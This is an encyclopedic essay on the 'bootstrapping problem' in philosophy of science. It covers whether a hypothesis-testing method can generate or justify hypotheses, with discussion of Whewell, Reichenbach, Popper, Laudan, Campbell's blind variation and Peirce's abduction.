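# Can the scientific method generate or justify its own hypotheses?

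## The problem: a test needs a hypothesis to start from

The scientific method, in its textbook form, is a way of testing hypotheses. A scientist proposes a hypothesis, works out what it implies about something observable, makes the observation, and keeps or drops the hypothesis depending on the result. The scientist needs a hypothesis before testing can begin, and the rules of testing do not provide a way to find one. The *bootstrapping problem* is the question of whether a method that tests hypotheses can also generate them, or justify them and itself. Epistemologists also use "bootstrapping" for two narrower ideas that bear on whether a method can check itself.

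Suppose that a chemist in the early 1770s heats a metal in air and finds that it has become heavier. The accepted theory holds that burning or heated bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, so the metal should have become lighter. The result is an anomaly, an observation that conflicts with the theory. The chemist has the equipment and materials for more experiments, but no hypothesis to test. More careful weighing can confirm that the metal gains weight, but someone has to think of an explanation before the chemist can test it.

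Antoine Lavoisier was in a similar position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, following the historian Thomas Kuhn, describes how Lavoisier saw before 1774 that something was wrong with the phlogiston theory but could get no further. The chemists Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley both obtained a gas by heating solids, but Scheele's work was not published until after 1777, and Priestley did not recognise his gas as a new kind. Lavoisier did not present the oxygen theory of combustion until 1777.

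Once scientists have a hypothesis, they have a clear way to proceed. They deduce a prediction from it and test the prediction, a pattern philosophers call *hypothetico-deductive*. William Whewell mentions a musical example in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded Upon Their History* (1847). Four similar strings of equal length carry weights of 1, 4, 9 and 16 units. The hypothesis is that a string's rate of vibration is proportional to the square root of the weight. The square roots are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the rates should be in those proportions. A ratio of 2 to 1 is an octave, 3 to 2 a fifth and 4 to 3 a fourth. If the strings are plucked in order, the pitch should therefore rise by an octave, then a fifth, then a fourth, which anyone with a decent ear can check.

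Fatollahi (2026), in *The Method of Hypotheses in Early Modern Natural Philosophy*, takes the rule for interpreting a test result from the philosopher Carl Hempel. If the prediction is false, the hypothesis must be rejected; if it is true, the hypothesis gains some support but is not proved, since a different hypothesis might imply the same three intervals. But the prediction usually depends on further assumptions (here, that the strings are equally thick and made of the same material), so a wrong note may be evidence against one of those instead.

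None of these steps produces the square-root rule. Someone had to think of it first. A wrong note would not produce a replacement either, because it would eliminate only that rule and leave all the others possible.

### Three questions

The bootstrapping problem contains three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

A method can produce hypotheses in a weak sense. Someone could write down every formula of up to ten symbols that links weight to pitch, and the list would include the square-root rule. The serious disagreement is over whether any procedure can produce good hypotheses with a reasonable amount of work, and whether it can produce new concepts as well as new arrangements of old ones.

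*Does a hypothesis's origin bear on its credibility?* This question is separate from whether a method produced the hypothesis. The clerk followed a method, but a formula's place on the list is no reason to believe it. An experienced physician may be unable to say how a diagnosis came to mind, and no manual may be able to teach the skill, but colleagues may still be right to take that physician's suspicion more seriously than a first-year student's.

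*Can anyone test how people produce hypotheses?* A *hypothesis generator* is any process that yields hypotheses, such as a person's judgement, a rule of thumb, a survey of data or a computer program. An observer could measure a generator's *hit rate*, the share of its past hypotheses that turned out to be true or to predict well, without knowing how the generator works. It is less clear what that hit rate justifies expecting of the generator's next hypothesis, or whether measuring it already relies on the method being questioned.

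Philosophers have often confused these questions. Larry Laudan (1980), in *Why was the Logic of Discovery Abandoned?*, complained that few areas of the philosophy of science had produced more nonsense than this one. Norwood Russell Hanson defended a logic of discovery, but by Laudan's account his method was one for evaluating hypotheses. Hans Reichenbach thought discovery had no philosophical significance, yet he recommended the straight rule of induction, which projects an observed frequency onto unobserved cases. Laudan pointed out that this rule is clearly a way of discovering regularities. Karl Popper denied in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that there is a logic of discovery.

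### Discovery, pursuit and justification

The *context of discovery* is how someone actually arrived at a hypothesis, whether through an analogy, a table of data or a remark over lunch. The *context of justification* is how evidence and argument support or refute the hypothesis once it has been stated. Many writers add *pursuit*, the decision, made before any test has been run, to spend effort on developing and testing a hypothesis. The reasons for pursuing a hypothesis differ from the reasons for accepting it. A chemist may sensibly spend a month on an idea that is probably wrong if testing it takes few resources and the idea would matter a great deal if it were right.

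According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers use the word "discovery" differently. Some use it only for the flash of insight, and others use it for the whole of successful science. Some count pursuit as part of discovery, and others as part of justification.

Real research does not follow the sequence that the usual order of the three words suggests. Johannes Kepler left an unusually full account of his work on the orbit of Mars. By Whewell's count, he tried nineteen hypotheses and calculated the results of each before he settled on the ellipse. Those calculations were tests, and they all came before the discovery. Lavoisier was already arguing for his theory in 1777, while its central idea was still taking shape. At that time he took oxygen to be a "principle of acidity", and oxygen gas to be that principle combined with caloric, the supposed matter of heat.

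Reichenbach, who made the two "contexts" famous, did not intend them as stages either. According to Laudan, in *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social*, they are two accounts of the same episode. One is a full historical narrative, and the other keeps only what bears on whether the theory is true. For example, a biography of Kepler and an assessment of the case for elliptical orbits could cover the same months of his work.

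Testing can eliminate only hypotheses that someone has already put forward, so, as Whewell saw, Kepler's nineteen attempts don't show that testing generates them. Sometimes the right hypothesis is close to the failed ones. Willebrord Snell's law of refraction is so similar to the ones Kepler had tried that Whewell wondered how Kepler missed it. More often, the right hypothesis needs an idea that none of the failed ones contained. Aristotle knew as well as Archimedes did in what proportion weights balance on a lever, but he looked for the reason in the geometry of the circle, while Archimedes looked for it in pressure. Rejecting explanations based on circles would not have led Aristotle to the idea of pressure.

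### From methods of discovery to the test of consequences

Early modern writers on method had promised more than this. Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum* (1620) described a procedure for finding the hidden nature that produces a visible property. The investigator collects and tabulates cases in which the property is present and cases in which it is absent, evaluates the tables, and refines the first result by further trials. In Bacon's worked example, heat, the sun's rays go into one table and the moon's, which do not warm, go into another. In the *Opticks*, Isaac Newton recommended what he called analysis, which involves making experiments and observations, drawing general conclusions from them by induction, and so moving from effects to causes and from particular causes to more general ones. Elsewhere he declared that he did not "feign hypotheses".

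Both men meant these procedures to discover knowledge and justify it at the same time. Nickles (1998), in *Discovery, logic of*, compares this to logical derivation, in that a claim had the strongest justification available because it was reached by the correct method. Whether Newton's derivations do lend a special kind of support is still debated. Bacon's version had little practical success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Method* says that convincing examples of scientists who used it are hard to find, but that Robert Boyle and William Harvey worked in something like its spirit.

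In *Novum organon renovatum* (1858), Whewell set out to renew Bacon's book but gave up its central hope, an instrument that would let anyone construct truths as a pair of compasses lets anyone draw a circle. Whewell replied that no art of discovery is possible, because every step calls for invention and sagacity, which no rule can give. He distinguished three elements in a discovery. The first is a "happy thought, of which we cannot trace the origin". The discoverer then develops the thought by what Whewell called *colligation*, binding scattered facts together under a conception that the facts did not themselves contain. Kepler's third law, for instance, relates the planets' periods to their distances through squares and cubes, which Kepler had to supply himself. Colligation is slow, and the discoverer alternates between refining the measurements and clarifying the conception. The last element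 is verification, in which the result must fit the known facts and predict new ones. The result is stronger still if it also explains facts of a different kind from those that suggested it, which Whewell called *consilience*.

Whewell thought the happy thought could not be taught, but he did not regard it as luck. Thousands of people had seen things fall before Newton did, and if the story of the apple is true, the apple was only "the spark which discharges a gun already loaded and pointed". He also thought rules could help inquirers avoid the wrong kind of concept, such as the purely mechanical ones physiologists had used to try to explain life. The only step he placed beyond method was finding the first unifying idea in a subject. Once someone has found it, technical methods such as least squares can do much of the remaining work.

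Later readers kept less of this than they might have. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* notes that for Whewell a colligation, if the discoverer did it properly, already gave a hypothesis some support before any new prediction came in. His critic John Stuart Mill underrated that middle phase, and so did those who remembered Whewell as a forerunner of the hypothetico-deductive view. What survived was an inexplicable thought at one end and a test at the other. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Nickles writes, the method of hypothesis was displacing the logic of discovery as the official method of science, and in the twentieth Popper and most of the logical positivists completed the change. The outcome was *consequentialism* about evidence, the view that only a hypothesis's tested consequences support it. (It has nothing to do with consequentialism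 in ethics.)

Historians have questioned twentieth-century philosophers' division of this history into an era that trusted the right procedure and a later one that trusted the test. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that there was no such sharp contrast, since writers proposed judging hypotheses by their consequences throughout the eighteenth century. It also reports that the older believers in method were more pragmatic than this division suggests, claiming only moral certainty, the kind that is enough to act on. Commentators disagree about how much certainty Newton sought. Some think he eventually settled for high probability, while Kirsten Walsh, in *Newton*, argues that he aimed at certainty to the end.

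Fatollahi traces the overlap back to the seventeenth century, when Boyle, René Descartes, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and Christiaan Huygens all accepted hypotheses largely because of what those hypotheses explained. All four compared the natural philosopher to someone breaking a cipher. Suppose a reader guesses that each letter stands for the next one in the alphabet, and Latin words then appear all down the page. Some other key might be the true one, but a simple key that was wrong would almost certainly have failed by then. This support comes from the hypothesis's consequences, but it goes beyond the bare hypothetico-deductive kind because it also depends on how the hypothesis compares with its rivals. In his notes on what makes a hypothesis excellent, Boyle asks for successful predictions, but also that the hypothesis be the simplest of the good ones and the only one that explains the phenomena,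 or at least explains them so well. Fatollahi grants that some of Descartes's remarks, taken singly, would also fit the plain hypothetico-deductive view.

Newton resisted all this. In a draft for the *Opticks* from the 1690s, he proposed that small particles attract and repel one another at short distances. He listed many phenomena that followed easily from this idea and seemed inexplicable without it, including the cohesion of bodies and the rise of water in narrow glass tubes. He called the hypothesis very probable but would not assert that it was true, because he could not prove it. Newton and his contemporaries were thus already arguing over whether to justify a theory by derivation or by testing its consequences. For those who favored hypotheses, the strength of a case depended partly on the weakness of its rivals, and so on which rivals anyone had thought of.

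## The view that a hypothesis's origin does not matter

By the middle of the twentieth century, most philosophers of science were consequentialists about evidence, meaning they held that only tests support a hypothesis. Many of them concluded that it makes no difference whether the hypothesis came from a careful survey of data, a mistake or a dream.

The standard example is August Kekulé's dream about benzene. In 1865 the German chemist proposed that benzene's six carbon atoms form a closed ring. He later said that the idea had come to him while he dozed by the fire and saw a snake seize its own tail. Nobody would accept a molecular structure because of a dream, but chemists could test this one. If the six positions on the ring are equivalent, replacing one of benzene's hydrogen atoms with a chlorine atom should always give the same compound. Replacing two should give three compounds, because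 the chlorines can be on neighboring carbons, on carbons with one other between them, or on opposite sides of the ring. In an open chain, the end positions would differ from the middle ones, so even a single replacement could give several compounds. Chemists counted the compounds, and the numbers fitted the ring.

Kekulé told the story of the dream in public in 1890, 25 years after he published the ring, and some historians think he made it up. Others accept that he had some such daydream but point out that he had already spent years working on how carbon atoms link together. These doubts don't affect the view that origin is irrelevant, because the number of chlorine compounds is the same whether Kekulé had the dream, invented it or misremembered it. They do weaken the dream as evidence that ideas come from nowhere.

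The view still has defenders. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, uses Kekulé's dream and the accidental discovery of penicillin to argue that rigorous justification makes a discovery scientific, whatever its origin. Mo applies this to a collaboration on the mathematics of knots, where researchers used neural networks to find patterns that suggested conjectures. Mathematicians then proved theorems, and the proofs hold even if nobody can explain how the networks found the patterns. In fields without proofs, Mo wants researchers to keep a full record of their work, because a finished paper can hide that they ran many analyses and reported only the best. That record mostly concerns how researchers chose and ran their tests, which matters on any view of evidence.

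### Reichenbach's two contexts

The vocabulary for this view comes from Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Reichenbach wanted to settle which facts about science a theory of knowledge should study. He first separated facts that belong to the content of a science, such as that astronomers point telescopes at stars, from facts that have nothing to do with it, such as that astronomers are often musical, and set the latter aside.

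Reichenbach then separated the theory of knowledge from psychology. He wrote that actual thinking is vague and fluctuating, and that scientists of genius have never felt bound to reason in narrow logical steps. The philosopher therefore studies a "logical substitute" for the thinking, which Reichenbach called a *rational reconstruction*, a term he borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. It supplies the steps that the thinker skipped and omits whatever is logically irrelevant. Reichenbach compared it to the form in which a mathematician publishes a proof, which differs from how the mathematician found it. A reconstruction of Kekulé's reasoning would include what he knew about carbon's bonds and benzene's compounds, but not his dream of a snake by the fire.

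Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, points out that Reichenbach required a reconstruction to correspond to the scientist's actual thinking, so it must preserve any logical errors. Judging whether the argument is good is a separate step, which Reichenbach called the critical task. On Aufrecht's reading, his context of justification is therefore largely a tidied description of the scientist's thinking. Later philosophers usually meant something else. Paul Hoyningen-Huene, for example, took the core of the distinction to be the difference between describing how someone came to accept a claim and evaluating whether the claim is justified.

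Reichenbach excluded the psychology of discovery, but he did not show that nothing in a hypothesis's history could count in its favour. If Kekulé reached the benzene ring partly by reasoning from carbon's bonds, that reasoning belongs in Reichenbach's reconstruction even though it also helped produce the idea.

Reichenbach may also have excluded too much from the context of justification. Laudan objects that some of the best reasons scientists have for preferring a theory do not bear on its truth, so Reichenbach's scheme left those reasons for psychologists and sociologists to study. In the 1960s cosmologists gave up the steady-state theory, on which the universe has always looked much as it does now, because it did not explain the newly discovered cosmic background radiation. According to Laudan, the radiation did not refute the theory, but scientists reasonably expect a good theory to explain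 such things.

### Popper on having ideas

Popper had drawn a similar line four years earlier, in the German original of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that conceiving a theory neither calls for logical analysis nor is open to it. He held that how a new idea occurs to someone, whether a musical theme, a dramatic conflict or a scientific theory, is a question of fact for empirical psychology. The logic of knowledge deals with other questions, such as whether the idea is testable and whether it contradicts other statements.

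Popper made two claims. The first is that logical analysis of how ideas arise is impossible, because no logical method produces new ideas. Philosophers later named this the "discovery machine" objection. The second is that such an analysis would be irrelevant to whether an idea is any good. A machine that regularly produced promising new theories would refute the first claim, but Popper would still have wanted each theory tested and given it no credit for coming from the machine. He mocked the practice of crediting a theory for its origin as proof by pedigree.

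### Laudan's argument

Popper asserted that a hypothesis's origin is irrelevant. Laudan's 1980 paper gave a historical argument for why philosophers had come to think so. Aufrecht (2010) sets out that argument in *Values in Science*.

Successful tests can never rule out every rival theory that makes the same predictions. In 1869, for example, the chemist Albert Ladenburg proposed that benzene's carbon atoms sit at the corners of a prism, which gives the same counts of chlorine compounds as the ring. Bacon and Newton hoped to remove this uncertainty by deriving theories from observation.

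It lost that advantage when philosophers accepted that derivations from observation are fallible too. The kind of knowledge they had in mind also mattered. An investigator might use a rule to get from observations of several gases to the law that all gases expand when heated. It is much harder to imagine a rule that leads to a complicated theory, especially one about unobservable things. But anyone who has such a theory can still work out its consequences and test them.

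Suppose two chemists propose the same structure for a molecule. One reached it by a careful procedure and the other saw it in a dream. Every test will come out the same way for both. If only tests provide support, the two chemists' cases are equally strong. The procedure might save years of work, but that is a practical benefit. Laudan concluded that since the rise of consequentialism there has been no philosophical reason to look for a logic of discovery. He treated pursuit as separate from both discovery and justification.

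Laudan gave up part of this in 1983, when he conceded in a reply to the philosopher Robert McLaughlin that fallibilism, the view that no method of inquiry guarantees truth, does not rule out looking for a logic of discovery. The concession is hard to avoid, because tests are fallible too and nobody gives up testing for that reason. A method that found true hypotheses more often than guesswork does would be worth having even if it usually failed.

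After the concession, Laudan's case rests entirely on consequentialism. The example of the two chemists can't support consequentialism, because it assumes that only tests count, which Nickles and others deny. The example also leaves out the period before any test, when someone with money for one experiment has to choose between a structure from a careful procedure and a different one from a dream.

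### Blind variation and selective retention

People who think a hypothesis's origin is irrelevant to its justification do not have to explain where hypotheses come from. But if there is no method for producing good ones, it would help to know how scientists get them. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell offered an explanation he called *blind variation and selective retention*. People produce many ideas without knowing which will work, test them in their heads or in the world, and keep the few that survive as the starting point for the next round.

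A comparison with biology helps explain what Campbell meant by "blind". A mutation is blind because its usefulness to the organism does not make it more likely to occur. Similarly, a guess is blind if its being correct did not make the person more likely to produce it. A clerk's alphabetical list of formulas therefore consists of blind guesses, because a formula's truth does not affect its place in the alphabet. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, notes that Campbell never required blind ideas to be random, though Simonton had once written as if he did. Campbell gave examples and some criteria for "blind" but no precise definition, and he later tried replacing the word with "unjustified".

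Real hypotheses don't look random. As Stein and Lipton (1989) put it in *Where Guesses Come From*, if conjectures were random, it would be a miracle that astronomers usually come up with hypotheses about asteroids rather than steroids. Stein and Lipton defend Campbell in two ways.

One defence is that most of the failed guesses are hidden. Stein and Lipton borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A swindler writes to 1,024 gamblers, telling half of them that a team will win its next match and the other half that it will lose. After the match he drops everyone who got the wrong prediction and repeats the trick with the rest. After five matches, 32 gamblers have received only correct predictions, and they may well believe he can see the future. A scientist's success might look inspired for the same reason. The scientist may have discarded other ideas unconsciously, forgotten them,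 or hit on the right one by luck and invented a respectable argument afterwards. But unrecorded guesses are hard to check for, so almost any discovery could be explained this way. Even Stein and Lipton think it "wild" to suppose that Kepler found his laws simply by unseen random guessing.

Stein and Lipton's main defence relies on *heuristics*, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing success. A chemist puzzled by a compound's behaviour looks first at how similar compounds behave. This rule guides the chemist's guess, but the chemist learned it by keeping what had worked and dropping what had not. Stein and Lipton compare this to the evolution of wings. Half a wing is no use for flying, but it may have survived because it helped an animal trap insects, and later variation could then build on it. They accept that some heuristics are innate, but argue that most came from earlier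 rounds of blind trial and selection.

Campbell called these shortcuts "vicarious selectors". According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, he used the term to explain how trials that were blind at first could become an intelligent search guided by earlier knowledge. For example, a chemist who knows that carbon normally forms four bonds can use that rule, instead of an experiment, to reject a structure that gives it five. In Campbell's view, anyone who guesses wisely is drawing on existing knowledge, which someone first had to acquire by going beyond what was known at the time, and that can only be done blindly.

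This makes the theory hard to test, because if every well-aimed guess counts as the product of earlier blind ones, it is not obvious what could count against the theory. Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles* quotes the reply that the theory is at least not true by definition, because one can imagine a world in which people gain knowledge by prayer, and a long philosophical tradition held that they gain it by passively absorbing associations. That is a fair answer to the charge that the theory is empty, but it is not evidence that scientists' hypotheses arose the way Campbell described.

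There is little such evidence. Campbell relied heavily on nineteenth- and early twentieth-century writers such as Alexander Bain, Ernst Mach and Henri Poincaré. Simonton derived from the theory a testable prediction that the share of a creator's works that succeed should not depend on how many the creator produces. Several studies have challenged this prediction. Simonton now thinks the prediction was a mistake, because Campbell's theory concerns individual thoughts and not finished works. If he is right, the unfavourable results do not count against the theory, but favourable results would not have supported it much either.

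Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggested that the dispute had lasted half a century because neither side had defined its terms. His 2022 paper gives each idea three scores between 0 and 1: the initial probability *p* that the person produces the idea, its eventual usefulness *u*, and the person's prior knowledge *v* of that usefulness. The idea's creativity is (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*), and its "sightedness" is *p* × *u* × *v*. With *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.5, creativity is about 0.41 and sightedness about 0.05. A perfectly sighted idea scores 1 on all three, so its creativity is zero. This result follows from the definitions, so someone who thinks that great scientists often know where to look can refuse to count that knowledge against their creativity.

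Gabora (2013) raises a more basic objection about selection. Each of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* changed the standards by which he judged the next, so he was not choosing the best from a set of competing sketches. The same could happen to a scientist who learns from a failed hypothesis what a good one would have to explain.

Popper came to accept something similar. According to *Popper's Darwinian Analogy* (Nanay, 2011), he originally took conjectures to be random in the way that mutations are, and he still wrote in those terms in 1961. His colleague Imre Lakatos then argued that a research programme, a series of related theories, develops in response to the objections it meets. What scientists propose next therefore depends on how their earlier proposals fared. In a footnote to a 1965 lecture, published in *Objective Knowledge* in 1972, Popper wrote that trial and error does not operate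 with "completely chance-like or random trials", because the organism learns from its mistakes, which makes some kinds of trial rarer. He never quite settled how far to take this. In a 1973 lecture he said that conjectures are not blind, but in a reply to critics written the same year he said that they are.

The footnote weakens Popper's claim that having ideas is not open to analysis, because philosophers can try to state what a scientist has learned to avoid and ask whether it was worth avoiding. It does not weaken his claim that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its merit.

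### Describing how people guess and advising them how to

Popper separated questions of fact, which he assigned to psychologists, from questions of validity, which he assigned to logicians. How Kekulé thought of the benzene ring is clearly a question of fact. But a chemist who is stuck can also ask for advice on how to look for a structure, and some advice is better than other advice, whether or not Kekulé followed any of it. Popper's division has no obvious place for advice, because it is neither a report of what anyone thought nor an assessment of a finished hypothesis.

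There could still be good rules for finding ideas even if Popper was right that ideas often come in ways nobody can reconstruct. Reichenbach made the parallel point about justification, writing that it is never a legitimate objection to an epistemological construction that people do not actually think that way. Untidy thinking is no more an argument against rules for generating hypotheses than against rules for assessing them. To that extent, the view does rest on confusing a description with a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many later philosophers of discovery agree that no procedure guarantees a correct hypothesis but still think philosophy should supply rules for improving the search.

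The confusion arose easily because "discovery" and "justification" had so many meanings. Aufrecht's 2010 study lists seven versions of the distinction that Hoyningen-Huene had found in the literature. They include contrasts between earlier and later stages of research, facts and norms, empirical and logical matters, and the fields of history and philosophy. An argument for one version may not support another. What Kekulé did by the fire and whether benzene is a ring are different questions, but the answer to one can still be evidence about the other. Doctors rely on this kind of evidence when a patient's travels help them identify an infection.

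Laudan's argument does not depend on the confusion. He could accept that there are good rules for finding hypotheses and still say that these rules only save time, without making the hypotheses they produce more credible. Answering him requires showing that the source of a hypothesis can be evidence for it.

### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. Aufrecht mentions two cases that show what is wrong with it. Sun worship inspired Kepler to put the sun at the centre of the earth's orbit. Marxist theory guided the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko in developing new ways to grow wheat, which failed. A critic who dismissed both ideas in advance because of their sources would have rejected Kepler's correct idea along with Lysenko's mistaken one. The good reason for rejecting Lysenko's methods is that they didn't work.

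A hypothesis's origin cannot refute it, but that does not show that origin is never evidence, a much stronger claim that people sometimes make. A stopped clock that reads noon does not show that it isn't noon. Still, someone who learns that the clock has stopped loses whatever reason the reading gave them to think it is noon. A working clock's reading is worth trusting because of how it was produced.

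Probability makes the difference precise. Let *H* be a hypothesis and *O* the fact that a particular source proposed it. Then *O* is evidence for *H* when the source was more likely to propose *H* if *H* is true than if it is false, that is, when P(*O* | *H*) is greater than P(*O* | not-*H*). The two probabilities are equal for the stopped clock and for the clerk with the alphabetical list. They are also equal for any source that is blind in Campbell's sense, since a blind source is no more likely to produce an idea because the idea is correct.

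A hypothesis's origin would never be evidence for it if every hypothesis came from a blind source, but Campbell's own theory gives a reason to doubt that every source is still blind. A chemist who has spent thirty years keeping the rules of thumb that worked may be more likely to propose a structure if it is the right one. Even if those rules began as blind guesses, the guesses they now guide need not be blind. Campbell's theory therefore fits Popper's account of how knowledge grows much better than it fits the claim that a hypothesis's source gives no reason to believe it.

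A hypothesis's origin can count in its favor only to a limited extent. If a chemist's suspicion rests only on facts that colleagues have already taken into account, treating the suspicion as further evidence would count those facts twice. The suspicion adds something when the chemist has noticed what the others missed or has weighed the same facts better. Strong tests can also make the origin unimportant. Chemists now have so much evidence about benzene that nothing anyone might learn about Kekulé's evening by the fire would change their minds. But many hypotheses have had only weak tests or none, and for them the origin can matter, including to what a successful test shows.

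A consequentialist can answer that the chemist earned this trust because tests confirmed the chemist's earlier suspicions. The support would then still come from tested consequences, including those of the chemist's other hypotheses.

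## The view that guessing follows a logic: abduction

Popper left the origin of hypotheses to psychologists, but the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce had already treated guessing as a form of reasoning. He called it *abduction*, reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it.

Peirce worked on abduction for most of his career, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reports a common complaint that his writings on it give no coherent picture. Philosophers today mostly use "abduction" to mean inference to the best explanation, or accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Peirce meant the earlier step of arriving at a hypothesis to test.

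### Peirce's schema

In *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, a lecture from 1903, Peirce gave the inference roughly this form:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The conclusion of an abduction is deliberately weak. Peirce wrote that it is asserted only "problematically or conjecturally", and he held that a hypothesis adopted this way is provisional until someone tests it.

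For Peirce, a fact is surprising when it goes against what people had reason to expect. In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), he said that a surprise upsets the habits of thinking behind an expectation and makes people want a new idea that connects the fact with their earlier experience. People ask why it is hard to walk on ice, because other things slide over it so easily, but few ask why it is tiring to walk on sand. Abduction therefore depends on prior beliefs, since someone without any would never be surprised.

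In *Science and Philosophy*, the seventh volume of his collected papers, Peirce describes a good example from his own scientific work. He ran the United States Coast Survey's pendulum experiments, which measured the strength of gravity by timing a pendulum's swing. A German observer named Albrecht had measured gravity in Berlin, and his value differed from Friedrich Bessel's earlier one by nearly 2 millimetres per second per second, or about one part in 5,000. This discrepancy, a serious error for such work, is the surprising fact, C.

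In 1875 General Baeyer of the Prussian survey suspected that the tripod holding the newer pendulums rocked slightly as they swung. His hypothesis is A. A rocking support makes a pendulum swing more slowly, so gravity seems weaker than it is. Bessel had checked that his own support was steady, so if the newer tripod rocked, a disagreement with his results would be a matter of course. There was therefore reason to suspect the tripod.

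Other experts were not persuaded. The tripod's designer, von Oppolzer, thought serious bending improbable, though he offered no calculation. Hirsch, another member of the pendulum committee, argued that the pendulum could hardly move the tripod. Peirce measured the tripod's flexibility in Geneva and found that it bent enough to account for the discrepancy. He later swung the same pendulum on the tripod and on a support seven times as rigid, and the periods differed as the theory predicted. The schema had given him a reason to make these measurements, which then provided the reason to believe the hypothesis.

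### Frankfurt's objection

In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that the new idea, A, already appears in the schema's second premise. To reason about what would follow if the tripod rocked, someone must first think of a rocking tripod. The schema is therefore a way to appraise a guess that someone has already made by other means. In this case the guess could have come from older writings. Thomas Young had worked out the effect of a yielding support long before, but by Peirce's account later observers had neglected those writings.

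Peirce's descriptions of abduction are inconsistent on this point. He called it the only logical operation that introduces a new idea, but in the 1903 lecture he equated it with *adopting* an explanatory hypothesis. Frankfurt considered whether abduction might be a filter for selecting which of the available hypotheses deserve a test. He rejected that reading too, because Peirce admitted that infinitely many hypotheses may account for the same facts, and a filter that lets all of them through would be of little use.

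The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply to this second objection. A hypothesis can imply a fact without explaining it. "Something made Albrecht's value differ from Bessel's" implies the discrepancy but doesn't explain it. If "a matter of course" means the hypothesis explains the fact satisfactorily, perhaps only a handful of hypotheses would pass. That might answer the objection, but someone would still have to supply the hypotheses to filter.

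Peirce thought that facts suggest a hypothesis by resembling its consequences. For example, a slow pendulum might remind an observer of a clock that once lost time on a loose shelf. This plausibly explains how people recall and transfer ideas they already have, but it is less helpful for explaining an idea whose consequences nobody has seen before.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now often distinguish two kinds of abduction. In *selective* abduction, someone chooses among known hypotheses, as a physician does when diagnosing a patient. In *creative* abduction, someone introduces a new hypothesis, such as a disease that nobody has described. It is an open question whether the line between them is sharp, since many new hypotheses modify old ones. Peirce's schema describes the physician's task fairly well, but it doesn't explain how a medical researcher thinks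 of a new disease.

### Hanson's types of hypothesis

Norwood Russell Hanson revived Peirce's idea in the 1950s and 1960s. *Essential Tensions in Scientific Discovery* (Paavola, 2001) recounts his complaint that philosophers studied only the "Logic of the Finished Research Report". Hanson argued that surprising observations are clues that can give scientists good reasons to look in one direction before they have a definite hypothesis, though he did not promise a manual for making discoveries.

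His version of the schema therefore yields a *type* of hypothesis. Scientists meet surprising phenomena that would not be surprising if a hypothesis of type H were true, so they have good reason to develop a hypothesis of that type.

This change partly answers Frankfurt's first objection. Baeyer could suspect the tripod without knowing exactly how it moved. Peirce later found that the top of the tripod rotates rather than simply shifting sideways, so points only a few centimetres apart move by very different distances. Someone still had to think of blaming the support, but that took less invention than the finished hypothesis. A surveyor can also make a short list of possible sources of error in a pendulum measurement, such as the clock, the air and the support.

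Hanson's best-known historical example was Kepler's discovery of the elliptical orbit of Mars. Scholars now widely agree that Hanson's reconstruction does not fit what Kepler did. The schema could still describe other discoveries, but Kepler's is no longer evidence that a great scientist used it.

Gilbert Harman and others also objected that Hanson's schema admits too many hypotheses. People at first blamed the Berlin discrepancy on a neglected correction for buoyancy, the air's slight upward push on the pendulum. Peirce thought this a strange explanation, but a large enough buoyancy error would have made the discrepancy a matter of course, and so would a faulty clock. Hanson's schema gives equal reason to elaborate all three hypotheses. An inquirer needs another reason to choose among them, and Peirce offered two, a natural talent for guessing and a set of rules for allocating effort.

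### The instinct for guessing right

Peirce wrote that abduction "is, after all, nothing but guessing", and he thought people were remarkably good at it. When something surprising happens in a laboratory, its cause could conceivably be the position of the planets or what the dowager empress was doing five hours earlier. If such hypotheses were as likely to be true as sensible ones, he argued, science could never have made any progress. If only one of a million conceivable hypotheses were true, someone trying them in random order would need about 500,000 guesses on average. Peirce thought that scientists of genius had seldom needed more than two or three guesses on fundamental questions, once the phenomena had been properly analysed.

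He claimed that good guessers may be wrong more often than right, but not many times more often, which is still vastly better than chance. He also held that inquirers must hope to reach the truth in a finite number of guesses, whatever the evidence, just as a general who has to capture a position must assume that it can be captured. That hope is a reason to keep guessing, but it doesn't make any particular guess more credible.

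The figure of two or three is hard to check because it depends on what counts as a guess. Peirce dismissed Kepler's nineteen orbits as an unfair description of the work, and added that the subject was not fundamental. Charles Darwin recalled that he had eventually given up or greatly modified every first hypothesis he could remember except his theory of coral reefs. Paavola reports that Howard Gruber, who studied Darwin's notebooks, credited him with something like 300 to 500 insights a year. Many of those were minor, but counting them all would give a very different figure from Peirce's.

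It is also unclear which guesses count as successes. Peirce worried that the solar system might drift into a region where the ether, the supposed medium of light waves, had a different density, which would make light unreliable as a standard of length. Physicists have since abandoned the ether. Some of the seemingly correct guesses that impressed Peirce may also have been wrong, though his contemporaries had not yet discovered it.

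Peirce gave an evolutionary explanation of why people guess better than chance. In his view, the human mind developed among objects that obey the laws of mechanics, so the ideas in those laws came to feel natural, and people readily guess what the laws are. Without these natural ideas to guide them, he thought, the odds against finding a suitable law would be infinite.

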